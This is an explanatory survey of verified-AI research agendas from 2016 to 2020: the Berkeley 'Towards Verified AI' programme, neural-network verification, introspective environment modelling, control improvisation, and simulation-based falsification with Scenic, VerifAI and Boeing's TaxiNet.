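# Verified AI research agendas from formal methods and industry, 2016–2020

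## What is verified AI, and why did it become an agenda in 2016?

Verified AI is research that tries to apply formal verification to systems that learn from data. Formal verification means proving, mathematically or with an algorithm that searches for a proof, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip makers and a few developers of critical software had relied on it for years before neural networks began to steer cars. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups set out to extend it to learning systems. The two best-known programmes were at the University of California, Berkeley, which focused on cars, aircraft and robots, and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which concentrated on neural networks themselves.

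The term "verified AI" comes from Berkeley. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), first released in July 2016, defines it as the goal of designing AI systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" relative to mathematical requirements. The word "ideally" matters because much of the Berkeley group's later work stops short of proof.

### What a verifier does

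Seshia and colleagues describe verification as starting from three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and a specification, Φ (phi), a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E and no otherwise. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the specification. Some tools also supply a proof with a yes.

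A bank's program for cash withdrawals reads the balance, checks that it covers the request, pays out, and writes the new balance. The specification is that the bank never pays out more than the account holds. A tester might try ten thousand withdrawals, one after another, and find no error. But if a couple with $100 in a joint account each request $100 from different machines at the same moment, and both machines read the balance before either writes the new one, the bank pays out $200. A verifier that checks every possible order of events will find this counterexample. If the programmer then locks the account from the reading to the writing, the verifier returns yes, which means the specification holds for every order of events that E allows, including those nobody thought of. If the engineer had modelled customers as arriving one at a time, the verifier would have returned yes for the faulty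 program too, and the proof would have been valid because E excluded simultaneous withdrawals.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and watching for failures. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot explain that finding ten failing inputs shows that at least ten exist, whereas a guarantee requires an upper limit on how many exist. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Falsification is related to testing, but directs the search toward counterexamples. It can find bugs that random trials would miss, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist. Seshia and colleagues nevertheless count such searches as formal verification when they start from a formal specification, though some people prefer to call them "semi-formal".

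Verifiers also differ in whether they are sound and complete. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete one can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys only sound methods, some of which give up completeness for speed. For example, suppose a controller's output actually ranges between 2 and 5 and must stay below 6. Computing the exact range may take days, but a rougher calculation quickly gives a wider range that is certain to contain it. If the wider range is 1 to 5.5, the property is proved. If it is 1 to 7, the tool can only return "unknown", because the 7 may be a real output or a result of the approximation.

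### The standard that chips and kernels had set

Industry became interested in proof after an expensive error. The first version of Intel's Pentium processor could very rarely divide two numbers incorrectly. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science* (Hager, Bryant and colleagues, 2017) puts the company's loss at $475 million. Intel then developed tools to check its arithmetic circuits for all possible inputs.

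In software, the example to follow was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the code before verification began in earnest. Verification found 144 more, mainly typing slips, misreadings of the specification and incomplete updates, many of which could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

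Klein and colleagues proved the kernel correct in a hostile environment, where user programs may do anything, whether benign, buggy or malicious. This was possible because user programs reach the kernel only through a narrow, well-defined interface. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some start-up code were correct, and they conceded that the proof does not show that the specification describes what users expect. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years, while small defects have surfaced in every class of unverified code, including the compiler and hardware assumptions.

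### What changes when the system learns

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. It passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function at each of its nodes. In most of the networks that concern verifiers this function is the ReLU, max(0, *x*), which turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest alone. If *z* is the list of values entering a layer, *W* the weights and *b* the constants, then the list that leaves it is

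ReLU(*Wz* + *b*).

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large collection of examples.

So every weight in S can be inspected, and a network that has stopped learning is in some ways simpler than a kernel. But a kernel's programmers can compare its code with their intentions, whereas a network has no line of code that states the rule for recognising a pedestrian, and no document sets out what that rule should be. The training data have to serve as that document, and they specify the intended behaviour only partly. A photograph labelled "pedestrian" gives the right answer for that photograph but not for the same street at dusk. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification could even be for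 a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. If a network also keeps learning after its release, a proof about its current weights may not hold once they change.

Adversarial perturbations made the gap visible. These are small changes to an input, chosen to make a network err, and in a photograph they can be too slight for a person to notice. They also gave verifiers something definite to prove. Liu and colleagues write the general problem as

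if *x* is in *X*, then *f*(*x*) is in *Y*,

where *f* is the network, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* a set of acceptable outputs. For robustness to small changes, a common choice of *X* is every image that differs from a given image by at most ε in any pixel, and *Y* is every output in which the right label still scores highest. The number ε is the perturbation radius. Testing cannot exhaust even a very small *X*. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 pixels, and if each may go up one shade, go down one shade or stay put, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10³⁷⁴.

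Even a complete proof of this property is limited. As Goodfellow and Papernot point out, it covers only images close to a single image, and nobody can list in advance all the images a network will be given. The size of the region is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep ε small because people agree that such tiny changes should not alter the label, but the true region where the label should stay the same is presumably larger and has a shape that is hard to define.

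The environment is also harder to specify, at least for a machine that moves about in public. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can precisely name all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic, let alone model everything that traffic might do. Letting the environment do anything, the approach that worked for seL4, is counterproductive on the road. If the model allows every other driver to swerve at any moment, almost every journey can end in a crash, and the verifier returns a large number of counterexamples that no engineer can use. The Berkeley paper groups these difficulties into five challenges, beginning with the environment.

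### Why 2016

A few specialists had started earlier. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella built a verifier for neural networks in 2010, but according to Goodfellow and Papernot it handled only one hidden layer, and Pulina and Tacchella demonstrated it on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. Turning this scattered work into an agenda took several outside pushes.

One was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and named formal methods among the fields that would have to contribute. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa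 Suleyman, signed it.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave the details in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the article that accompanied the letter. They separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"), and treated security and human control as further problems. In the short term, they wanted AI to run on verified foundations, and cited seL4 as an example of what was already possible. They also wanted proofs about the designs of AI systems themselves. They thought this most promising where engineers assemble an agent from distinct modules, so that guarantees about the parts combine into a guarantee about the whole. The main obstacle they saw was that ordinary software runs on a known machine, while a robot acts in a world that its designer knows only in part. They suggested that it might be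 practical to avoid modelling the real world by proving that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has.

Russell and colleagues' long-term requests were more speculative. They asked for ways to verify systems that modify or improve themselves, perhaps many times in succession. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish that another system like itself is reliable without becoming inconsistent. They left open whether anyone could get around this. They also wanted a theory that connects formal specifications to physical states, because without one it is hard to turn a proof about a robot's software into a claim about the robot itself.

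A theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the behaviour meets these requirements". The agent can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong, which is the problem of validity. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this goal by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof would have caught the mistake, because "desirable" has no formal definition against which to check a specification.

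Some money followed. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* names 37 teams as recipients of about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. At least two of the grants went to formal methods. The institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* lists $100,813 for a Stanford project on verifying mathematical properties of AI systems, and its *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* describes a plan to extend KeYmaera, a verifier for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. The sums were small and probably mattered less than the pressure from driverless cars.

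Nobody could test-drive autonomous vehicles far enough to assure their safety. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, cites a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, which found that assurance by traditional testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA (2017), the Pentagon's research agency, judged that it gives very little confidence about the rare, disastrous events that matter most here.

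The immediate prompt for the Berkeley paper was a series of four public workshops on AI that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted in 2016. The third, on safety and control, met at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, announced that 17 technical experts would take part and quoted the organiser, William Scherlis, on a "window of opportunity" to build safety into engineering practice while the field was still forming. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) illustrates the near-term problems under discussion with the example of an autonomous vehicle in a highway construction zone on a rainy night.

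Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) shows that the organisers invited people from both AI safety and formal methods. Dario Amodei of Google Brain spoke at a technical workshop on 27 June, the same month that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote, came out. The public day included a session on mathematical models and reasoning with Jeannette Wing of Microsoft and Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University, who had written about HACMS, a DARPA effort to build military software with formal methods. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in response to the university's open call for white papers for the technical workshop. The White House office published its conclusions that autumn. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, welcomed the recommendation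 to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and the challenges they bring.

In order of their entry, the main groups up to 2020 were these:

- Berkeley, from July 2016, worked on whole machines that contain learned parts, above all semi-autonomous cars.
- Oxford, from October 2016: Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, searched a small region around an image for any change that alters its label, although Goodfellow and Papernot note that the method's assumptions keep it from giving an absolute guarantee.
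- Stanford, from early 2017, built Reluplex, a verifier specialised for ReLU networks, and later Marabou.
- DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* sets the goal of "continual assurance", which engineers give provisionally at design time and update while the machine is in use, and DARPA (2020) still described the programme as under way that January.
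- ETH Zurich, from 2018, developed Ai2 and its successor ERAN, which calculate layer by layer what values a network can produce.
- DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team, publishing from 2018, trained networks in ways that make proofs about them easier to find.

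## What did the Berkeley paper "Towards Verified AI" propose?

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* outlines a research programme and contains no experiments. Seshia and colleagues name five obstacles to verifying a system that learns, and propose a principle for overcoming each. Three concern the inputs a verifier needs: the environment E, the specification Φ and the system S. The other two concern verification algorithms and the design of systems that are correct from the outset. Nearly all the examples come from driving.

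### Modelling the environment

Verification engineers usually deal with an unknown environment by over-approximating it, which means modelling it as able to do more than it ever will. This is sound, because a property that holds for every behaviour in the larger set also holds for the real ones. In traffic, though, it produces too many false alarms to be useful. If a car is overtaking a slow queue in the next lane, and the model lets any driver in the queue swerve at any moment, the only design that passes verification is a car that never overtakes. A model that rules out swerving is no better, since the proof stops applying as soon as one driver changes lane.

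Researchers can learn a model of drivers from data using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. But Seshia and colleagues note that the model's accuracy depends on which features the designer included and on the amount and variety of the data.

Their own proposal is introspective environment modelling. The engineer analyses the car's sensors and controls to find out which behaviours of the traffic it can cope with, instead of trying to predict what the traffic will do. The result is a set of assumptions, A, that is sufficient for Φ, and the car monitors A while it drives. What the engineer proves is

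A ⇒ Φ,

or "if A holds, so does Φ". An assumption that is never true would make this statement trivially correct, so A should ideally be the weakest one that works. "No car in the queue moves sideways at all" would also keep the overtaking car safe, but it would fail every time somebody drifted a few centimetres. A must also be cheap to check at run time, and if there is a human operator, the car should be able to explain to that person which assumption has failed. These demands conflict, and Seshia and colleagues accept that an engineer may have to settle for a stronger assumption than necessary because the weakest one is too hard to monitor.

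The paper's example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every other object while it moves. This requirement, Φ, means the car must at least sense its distance from those objects. The car may also track traffic lights, the number and speed of nearby vehicles, whether people are driving them, and what those people seem to intend. The condition A would cover all these quantities. Seshia and colleagues do not derive a specific A for this example.

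### The minimum-distance example with numbers

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, worked through an example by hand. An autonomous car travels at 20 metres per second (45 mph) in an empty lane. Five cars are moving slowly in a line in the lane to its right, and any of them may pull out. A laser scanner with a range of 300 metres covers the whole scene and is assumed, for simplicity, to measure every position and velocity perfectly. The true requirement is that the distance between the car and every object always stays above zero.

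The car cannot check this requirement, because it does not know every object in the world or what will happen later. Seshia therefore replaces it with a requirement that covers only the objects the sensors currently detect, and only the next τ seconds. He takes the braking distance to be 40 metres and sets τ to 2 seconds, the time he allows for a complete stop. (A car that brakes evenly from 20 metres per second over 40 metres actually needs 4 seconds. Two seconds is how long it takes to cover that distance without slowing down, so the numbers illustrate the method and should not be read as a safe margin.)

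The car's strategy is to drive straight on and brake when something moves into its path. Seshia concludes that it will avoid a collision if

*v*₁ < 1 m/s and *v*₂ < 0.5 m/s,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the sideways speeds of the two nearest cars in the queue. The other three are beyond the braking distance, so A places no condition on them. Seshia does not explain why the two limits differ, but they fit a simple calculation. With lanes 3 metres wide and vehicles 2 metres wide, two cars in the middle of their lanes have 1 metre between them. If the autonomous car would reach the first car in one second and the second car in two, they would have to move sideways at 1 and 0.5 metres per second to close the gap in time. The condition holds only for the current instant, and the car evaluates it afresh every few milliseconds.

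If assumption A fails, the proof no longer guarantees requirement Φ. Seshia wants the car to detect the failure and switch to a degraded mode that still guarantees a weaker requirement. For this to work, A has to fail well before Φ does, and his simple example does not ensure that. A car that swerves at 1.5 metres per second crosses a 1-metre gap in two-thirds of a second, less time than the autonomous car needs to stop.

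The problem is worse if the car cannot observe what matters. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van that blocks the scanner, the monitor still reports that A holds, and the car can hit the pedestrian while satisfying the requirement about detected objects. Seshia's formal definition excludes this case by requiring that, in every environment consistent with the sensor model, meeting the substitute requirement implies meeting the true one. The guarantee therefore depends on the sensor model. Real sensors are also noisy. If the speed estimate could be wrong by 0.2 metres per second, the monitor would have to treat any reading above 0.3 for the second car as a possible failure of A, and would raise more false alarms. Seshia admits that realistic sensor models are hard to build, but thinks they are easier to build than models of the world, because there are far fewer types of sensor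 than possible environments.

### Finding assumptions automatically

Even this small example took some tedious reasoning, so Seshia also describes an algorithm that he published with Wenchao Li, Sadigh and Sastry in 2014. It treats driving as a game between the car and its environment. If the environment has a winning strategy, the algorithm draws a graph of all the ways the environment can force the car to violate Φ. It then looks for a set of edges whose removal separates the starting position from every failure. Each removed edge becomes an assumption of the form "if the situation is now *a*, the next situation will not be *b*". The designer can require these edges to lie at least *T* steps before any failure, so a driver has time to take over.

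Seshia's demonstration has two lanes divided into ten numbered regions. One car must keep another in view while a third can get in the way. The follower starts in region 4, the leader in region 6 and the third car in region 1. With *T* = 1, the algorithm produces three forbidden moves. Together, they bar the third car from jumping to region 5, and from advancing to region 3 while the leader stays put. If the third car makes a forbidden move, the controller warns the driver one step before the follower might lose sight of the leader.

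Seshia says the algorithm is hard to scale because it lists situations one by one. Three cars in ten regions can be arranged in at most 720 ways, while ten cars in a thousand regions can be arranged in about 10³⁰. The algorithm also works only where dividing the road into regions is a sensible way to plan, and its sensor model is very simple.

Later work found assumptions for richer systems. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) starts from a requirement on a component's output and infers conditions on its input signals that guarantee it. The algorithm tries longer formulas only when shorter ones fail, so that engineers can read the result. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system into conventional components, which engineers can model, and a second part containing the sensor and the neural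 network. Its algorithm computes the weakest assumption about the second part, so that the whole system is safe exactly when the sensor and network satisfy it. Proving that they do is infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody has a good mathematical model of the sensor or of outside conditions. The assumption is still useful for monitoring the system at run time and as a specification for training and testing the network. This is much like the Berkeley group's idea of using proofs for the conventional software and monitoring everything else.

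### Specifications and learned components

The second challenge is deciding what Φ should be. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, as the minimum-distance requirement does, without mentioning any learned component. If engineers still need a specification for the network itself, they could infer an approximate one from the network's behaviour.

The third challenge is to describe a learned component in a form that a verifier can handle. The principle is abstraction, which means replacing the network with a simpler mathematical object. Because a network's guarantees are usually probabilistic, the simpler object has to represent that uncertainty. Seshia and colleagues mention convex Markov decision processes, which describe how a system moves between states when the transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain limits.

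For example, suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in between 1 and 3 per cent of video frames, and the car fails to brake only if the detector misses the same pedestrian in two consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is between 1 and 9 in 10,000, and a cautious verifier would use the higher figure. But misses in neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame will probably still be there in the next. If an abstraction left this out, the resulting proof would be valid but would not apply to the real detector.

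Seshia and colleagues also hope that learning systems will explain their predictions in terms that a verifier can use. They trace the idea to explanation-based generalisation, 1980s research in which a program generalises from an example by explaining it with background knowledge. They do not show how to obtain such explanations from a deep network.

### Computational engines

Hardware verification became practical because of fast general-purpose tools, such as solvers that determine whether a logical formula can be true. The fourth challenge is to build equivalent tools for AI. A car is a hybrid system, meaning it combines continuous motion with discrete events such as a change of control mode. Even for simple, linear hybrid systems, no algorithm can always determine whether the system will reach a given state. Seshia and colleagues suggest either finding restricted classes of problem that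 are both tractable and realistic, or accepting methods that are incomplete or unsound.

They also want verifiers to return numbers as well as yes or no. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, shows how to do this for the distance requirement. If the car must stay more than *d* metres from an obstacle, the score for a run is

the smallest value of (distance − *d*) during the run.

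The score is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. With *d* = 2, runs whose closest approaches are 9, 5 and 2.5 metres all pass, but their scores are 7, 3 and 0.5. A search for counterexamples can therefore concentrate on situations like the third, which a yes-or-no verifier could not distinguish from the others.

The same engines should generate data for training and testing. Arbitrary changes to a photograph may produce images that no camera would record, and training on a badly skewed set of scenes may teach a network the wrong thing. The paper's suggested remedy is control improvisation. Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2014), in *Control Improvisation*, had defined this problem with musical improvisation as one application: a program produces melodies that obey certain rules, stay close to a reference tune and still vary. A generator of this kind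 has to satisfy three constraints:

- **Hard constraint:** every example must be legal. In a traffic scene, two cars may not occupy the same space.
- **Soft constraint:** at least a share 1 − *q* of the examples must also resemble real ones, where *q* is the tolerance that the designer chooses.
- **Randomness:** the probability of each legal example must lie between a lower limit λ and an upper limit ρ.

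A later paper of the same name, *Control Improvisation* (2017), gives an example using strings of three binary digits. The legal strings are those without two adjacent 1s: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. Only 000, 001 and 101 also meet the soft specification. Suppose *q* is 1/4. A generator can produce each of these three strings with probability 1/4, and 010 and 100 with probability 1/8 each. Its output then meets the soft specification with probability 3/4, exactly as the soft constraint requires. The constraint applies to the generator as a whole, so the generator can sometimes produce 010 without violating it. The probabilities also fit a lower limit of λ = 1/8, which keeps rare strings from disappearing, and an upper limit of ρ = 1/4, which keeps a few strings from appearing too often. If the designer lowered ρ to 1/6, no generator could exist, because five probabilities of at most 1/6 cannot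 add up to 1.

How hard such a generator is to build depends on how the designer writes the constraints. Fremont and colleagues found some versions of the problem that a program can solve efficiently, some that are at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and some that no algorithm can solve in general. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) extends the problem to a generator that takes turns with an opponent and must satisfy its constraints whatever the opponent does.

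### Correct-by-construction design

The fifth challenge, which Seshia and colleagues call perhaps the toughest, is to build a component so that it meets its specification from the start, instead of training it and then trying to verify it. They propose formal inductive synthesis, which constructs a program from examples while ensuring that it satisfies a formal specification. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe it as an exchange between a learner, which proposes candidates, and an oracle, which answers the learner's queries. In the most common form, counterexample-guided synthesis, the oracle looks for a case in which the candidate fails.

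Suppose the learner has to choose the distance at which a car starts to brake for an obstacle, for speeds of up to 20 metres per second, and that the car slows down by 5 metres per second every second. The loop might run like this:

1. The learner has seen one example, a car at 10 metres per second that took 10 metres to stop, and proposes 10 metres.
2. The oracle finds that a car at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres. The learner adds this case to its examples and proposes 22.5.
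3. The oracle returns a car at 20 metres per second, which needs 40 metres. The learner proposes 40.
4. The oracle finds no counterexample, and the loop ends.

How much is known about the final rule depends on the oracle. A verifier that covers every speed up to 20 metres per second proves the rule for those speeds, while an oracle that only searches for failures shows only that its search found none. If there are infinitely many candidates, the loop may never end. Jha and Seshia analyse how the loop's power changes with the kind of counterexample the oracle supplies and with the learner's memory. When the number of candidates is finite, they relate the loop's speed to the teaching dimension, a measure of how many examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the right candidate.

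Seshia and colleagues expect it to be "difficult, if not impossible" to build systems that are correct by construction in many domains, including autonomous driving, because verification is mostly undecidable and the environment is so hard to model. In such cases they propose combining proof at design time with monitoring and recovery at run time, for example by pairing a complex component with a simpler, verified backup.

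### How the definition changed

This doubt was not in the first draft. That draft, written by Seshia and Sadigh alone and dated 26 June 2016, defines verified AI as designing systems that are "provably correct" with respect to mathematical requirements, and the abstract released that July used the same phrase. By October 2017 the introduction had changed to "strong, ideally provable" assurances, but the abstract still said "provably correct". The July 2020 abstract adopted the weaker wording too, as did the revised article published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022.

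The list of challenges also changed. The 2016 draft treated generating training data and scaling up the verifiers as separate challenges, and its five did not include correct-by-construction design. By October 2017, the paper had merged the first two into "computational engines" and added design as the fifth, along with the verified backup and the doubt about driving. The new definition was weaker, but it probably lowered the ambition less than it seems to, because Seshia and Sadigh had already counted simulation-based searches as formal verification in the draft and accepted that some methods would be incomplete or unsound.

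The 2022 article gives three principles for each challenge, fifteen in all, and some are new in substance. For the environment, it now recommends probabilities where the data support them and over-approximation elsewhere. For learned components, it recommends searching over meaningful features of a scene, such as the colour of a car or the time of day, instead of individual pixels. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million colour values, whereas a few dozen numbers may be enough to describe the scene, but a verifier then needs a program that turns the description back into an image. The article also extends the earlier doubt about driving to many AI systems. It argues that they work in surroundings nobody can specify in advance, so there will always be environments for which no provable guarantee exists.

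"Towards Verified AI" assessed two of its most distinctive ideas in almost the same words in 2016 and 2022: extracting monitorable assumptions was feasible in simple cases, and control improvisation was still in its infancy. As advances, the 2022 version highlighted two open-source tools, Scenic and VerifAI, which the Berkeley team had applied to industrial systems in driving and aerospace.

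## How did the Berkeley group test cars and aircraft?

The Berkeley group mostly used falsification. They simulated the whole car or aircraft and searched for situations in which it broke a formal requirement. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) did not attempt a proof because their models combined neural networks with highly nonlinear physics, and sometimes with components whose inner workings they could not see. For such models, they write in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness".

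### Scoring a run

The engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Every formula in the versions they use also has a numerical score, which a program can calculate for any run:

- The score of a comparison, such as "distance > 2 m", is the margin: the distance minus 2.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's score.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two scores.
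- "Always A" takes the lowest score that A has at any moment.
- "Eventually A" takes the highest.

For example, suppose a car must always stay more than 2 metres from a pedestrian. If the simulator records distances of 9, 5, 2.6 and 3.1 metres, the run scores 0.6, the smallest margin above the 2-metre limit. An optimiser then repeatedly changes the scene, perhaps by having the pedestrian set off a little later, to find a run that scores below zero, which means a violation.

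The rules can also be combined, as in the requirement that an aircraft must, within 10 seconds, come within 1.5 metres of a line and then stay there. If the aircraft is 6, 3, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 metres from the line at five-second intervals, the margins are −4.5, −1.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest margin is −4.5 counting from the start, −1.5 counting from 5 seconds, and 0.3 counting from 10 seconds. The run scores 0.3, the highest of these three values, because the aircraft can meet the requirement from any of the three starting points.

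The score guides the search, but an optimiser can settle on a scene where every small change raises the score and miss a crash elsewhere. If a requirement combines a distance and a speed, the program has to compare metres with metres per second, so the engineer's choice of units affects where it searches.

### Searching only where perception matters

There are far too many possible camera images to search them all, so Dreossi and colleagues used the rest of the car to narrow the search. Their example was an automatic emergency braking system with a neural network that recognises obstacles. The method has four steps:

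1. Assume that the network is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.
2. Assume that it is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Keep the starting points that are safe in the first case and end in a crash in the second. This is the "region of uncertainty", where, as Seshia (2017) put it in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, the network's output "matters".
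4. Look for images in that region that the network misreads, and run the complete simulation with them.

In the experiment, the car started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that the system depended on the camera, so only starting points more than 30 metres away needed further analysis. The team varied the stationary vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the image, and sampled 1,000 combinations for each of two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3.

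AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. A car starting at 27 mph crashed, with a score of −23.86, when such a vehicle was 45 metres ahead in a dim picture. When the team moved the vehicle to one side, where AlexNet recognised it, the score rose to 9.09. Other mistakes were harmless. Inception-v3, for example, failed to recognise one vehicle less than 5 metres away, but the system relied on radar at that range. A test of the network alone would have counted both errors equally.

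High accuracy did not guarantee safety either. In a second simulator, the team gave control of the brakes to a network that distinguished cows from empty road with 95 per cent accuracy. When they ran simulations with the images the network had misread, the car hit the cow in most of them.

The region of uncertainty is an estimate, because the tool finds its edges by sampling. The two extreme assumptions may also miss some failures. For example, a network that alternates between right and wrong answers could make the car brake and release repeatedly, and cause a crash from a starting point that is safe under both assumptions. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could support a proof if a verifier checked the two simplified models and another procedure covered the whole region between them, but they leave this to future work.

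### Scenic and VerifAI

A search needs realistic scenes to choose from. If a program places a dozen cars at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. In the syntax of that paper, a program might read:

```
ego = Car
lead = Car offset by (-3, 3) @ (8, 40),
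    facing (-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance from ego to lead) > 10
require[0.8] (distance from ego to lead) < 25
```

The first line puts the car carrying the camera at a random point on a road. The next two place another car 8 to 40 metres ahead and up to 3 metres to either side, pointing within 5 degrees of the road's direction. The two `require` lines set a hard constraint and a soft one, as in control improvisation, and the soft one must hold in at least 80 per cent of scenes. Scenic satisfies them by generating scenes until one fits. For the programs Fremont and colleagues tried, this took at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds.

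They first used the Scenic language to improve training data. A car detector trained on 5,000 pictures from the video game Grand Theft Auto V did poorly when one car partly hid another. The team replaced 250 of the pictures with Scenic-generated pictures of partly hidden cars. Averaged over eight training runs, the share of the detector's detections that were correct rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent on partly hidden cars and stayed at about 73 per cent on the original kind of picture. In 2020 the group added moving agents to the language. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives the example of a badly parked car that pulls out in front of the car under test.

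Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, built the toolkit that connects Scenic to a simulator. It works in a loop:

1. A sampler chooses values for the scene, such as positions, colours and the time of day.
2. The simulator runs the machine in that scene.
3. A monitor calculates the temporal-logic score.
4. The toolkit stores the failures in an error table, and some samplers use the score to choose the next scene.
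5. Engineers look for patterns in the table, generate new training images, retrain the network and start again.

In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down car behind them. VerifAI varied the broken-down car's colour, and the network missed the cones when the car was orange. The lane change then began too late and the cars collided. An engineer can act on this counterexample more easily than on a list of altered pixels, because it shows what kind of image the training data should include.

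### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested a taxiing system trained by Boeing in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not initially disclose which images it had used for training, so the Berkeley team could not target known gaps in the training data. Their Scenic program varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Since the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the runway centreline,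 they gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this weaker requirement 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway. The team used the error table to identify several causes. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also failed about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. On clear afternoons its performance was erratic, and the team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the camera's view after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run then met the requirement,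 so the fault lay in the network rather than the controller.

The team then retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original set:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

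Most of the gain came from more varied images, and only a little from targeting known failures. The last network still tended to stray several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. Adding counterexamples could even lower the pass rate, which fell from 82 to 73 per cent when the team enlarged the random set by 20 per cent with pictures of the intersection.

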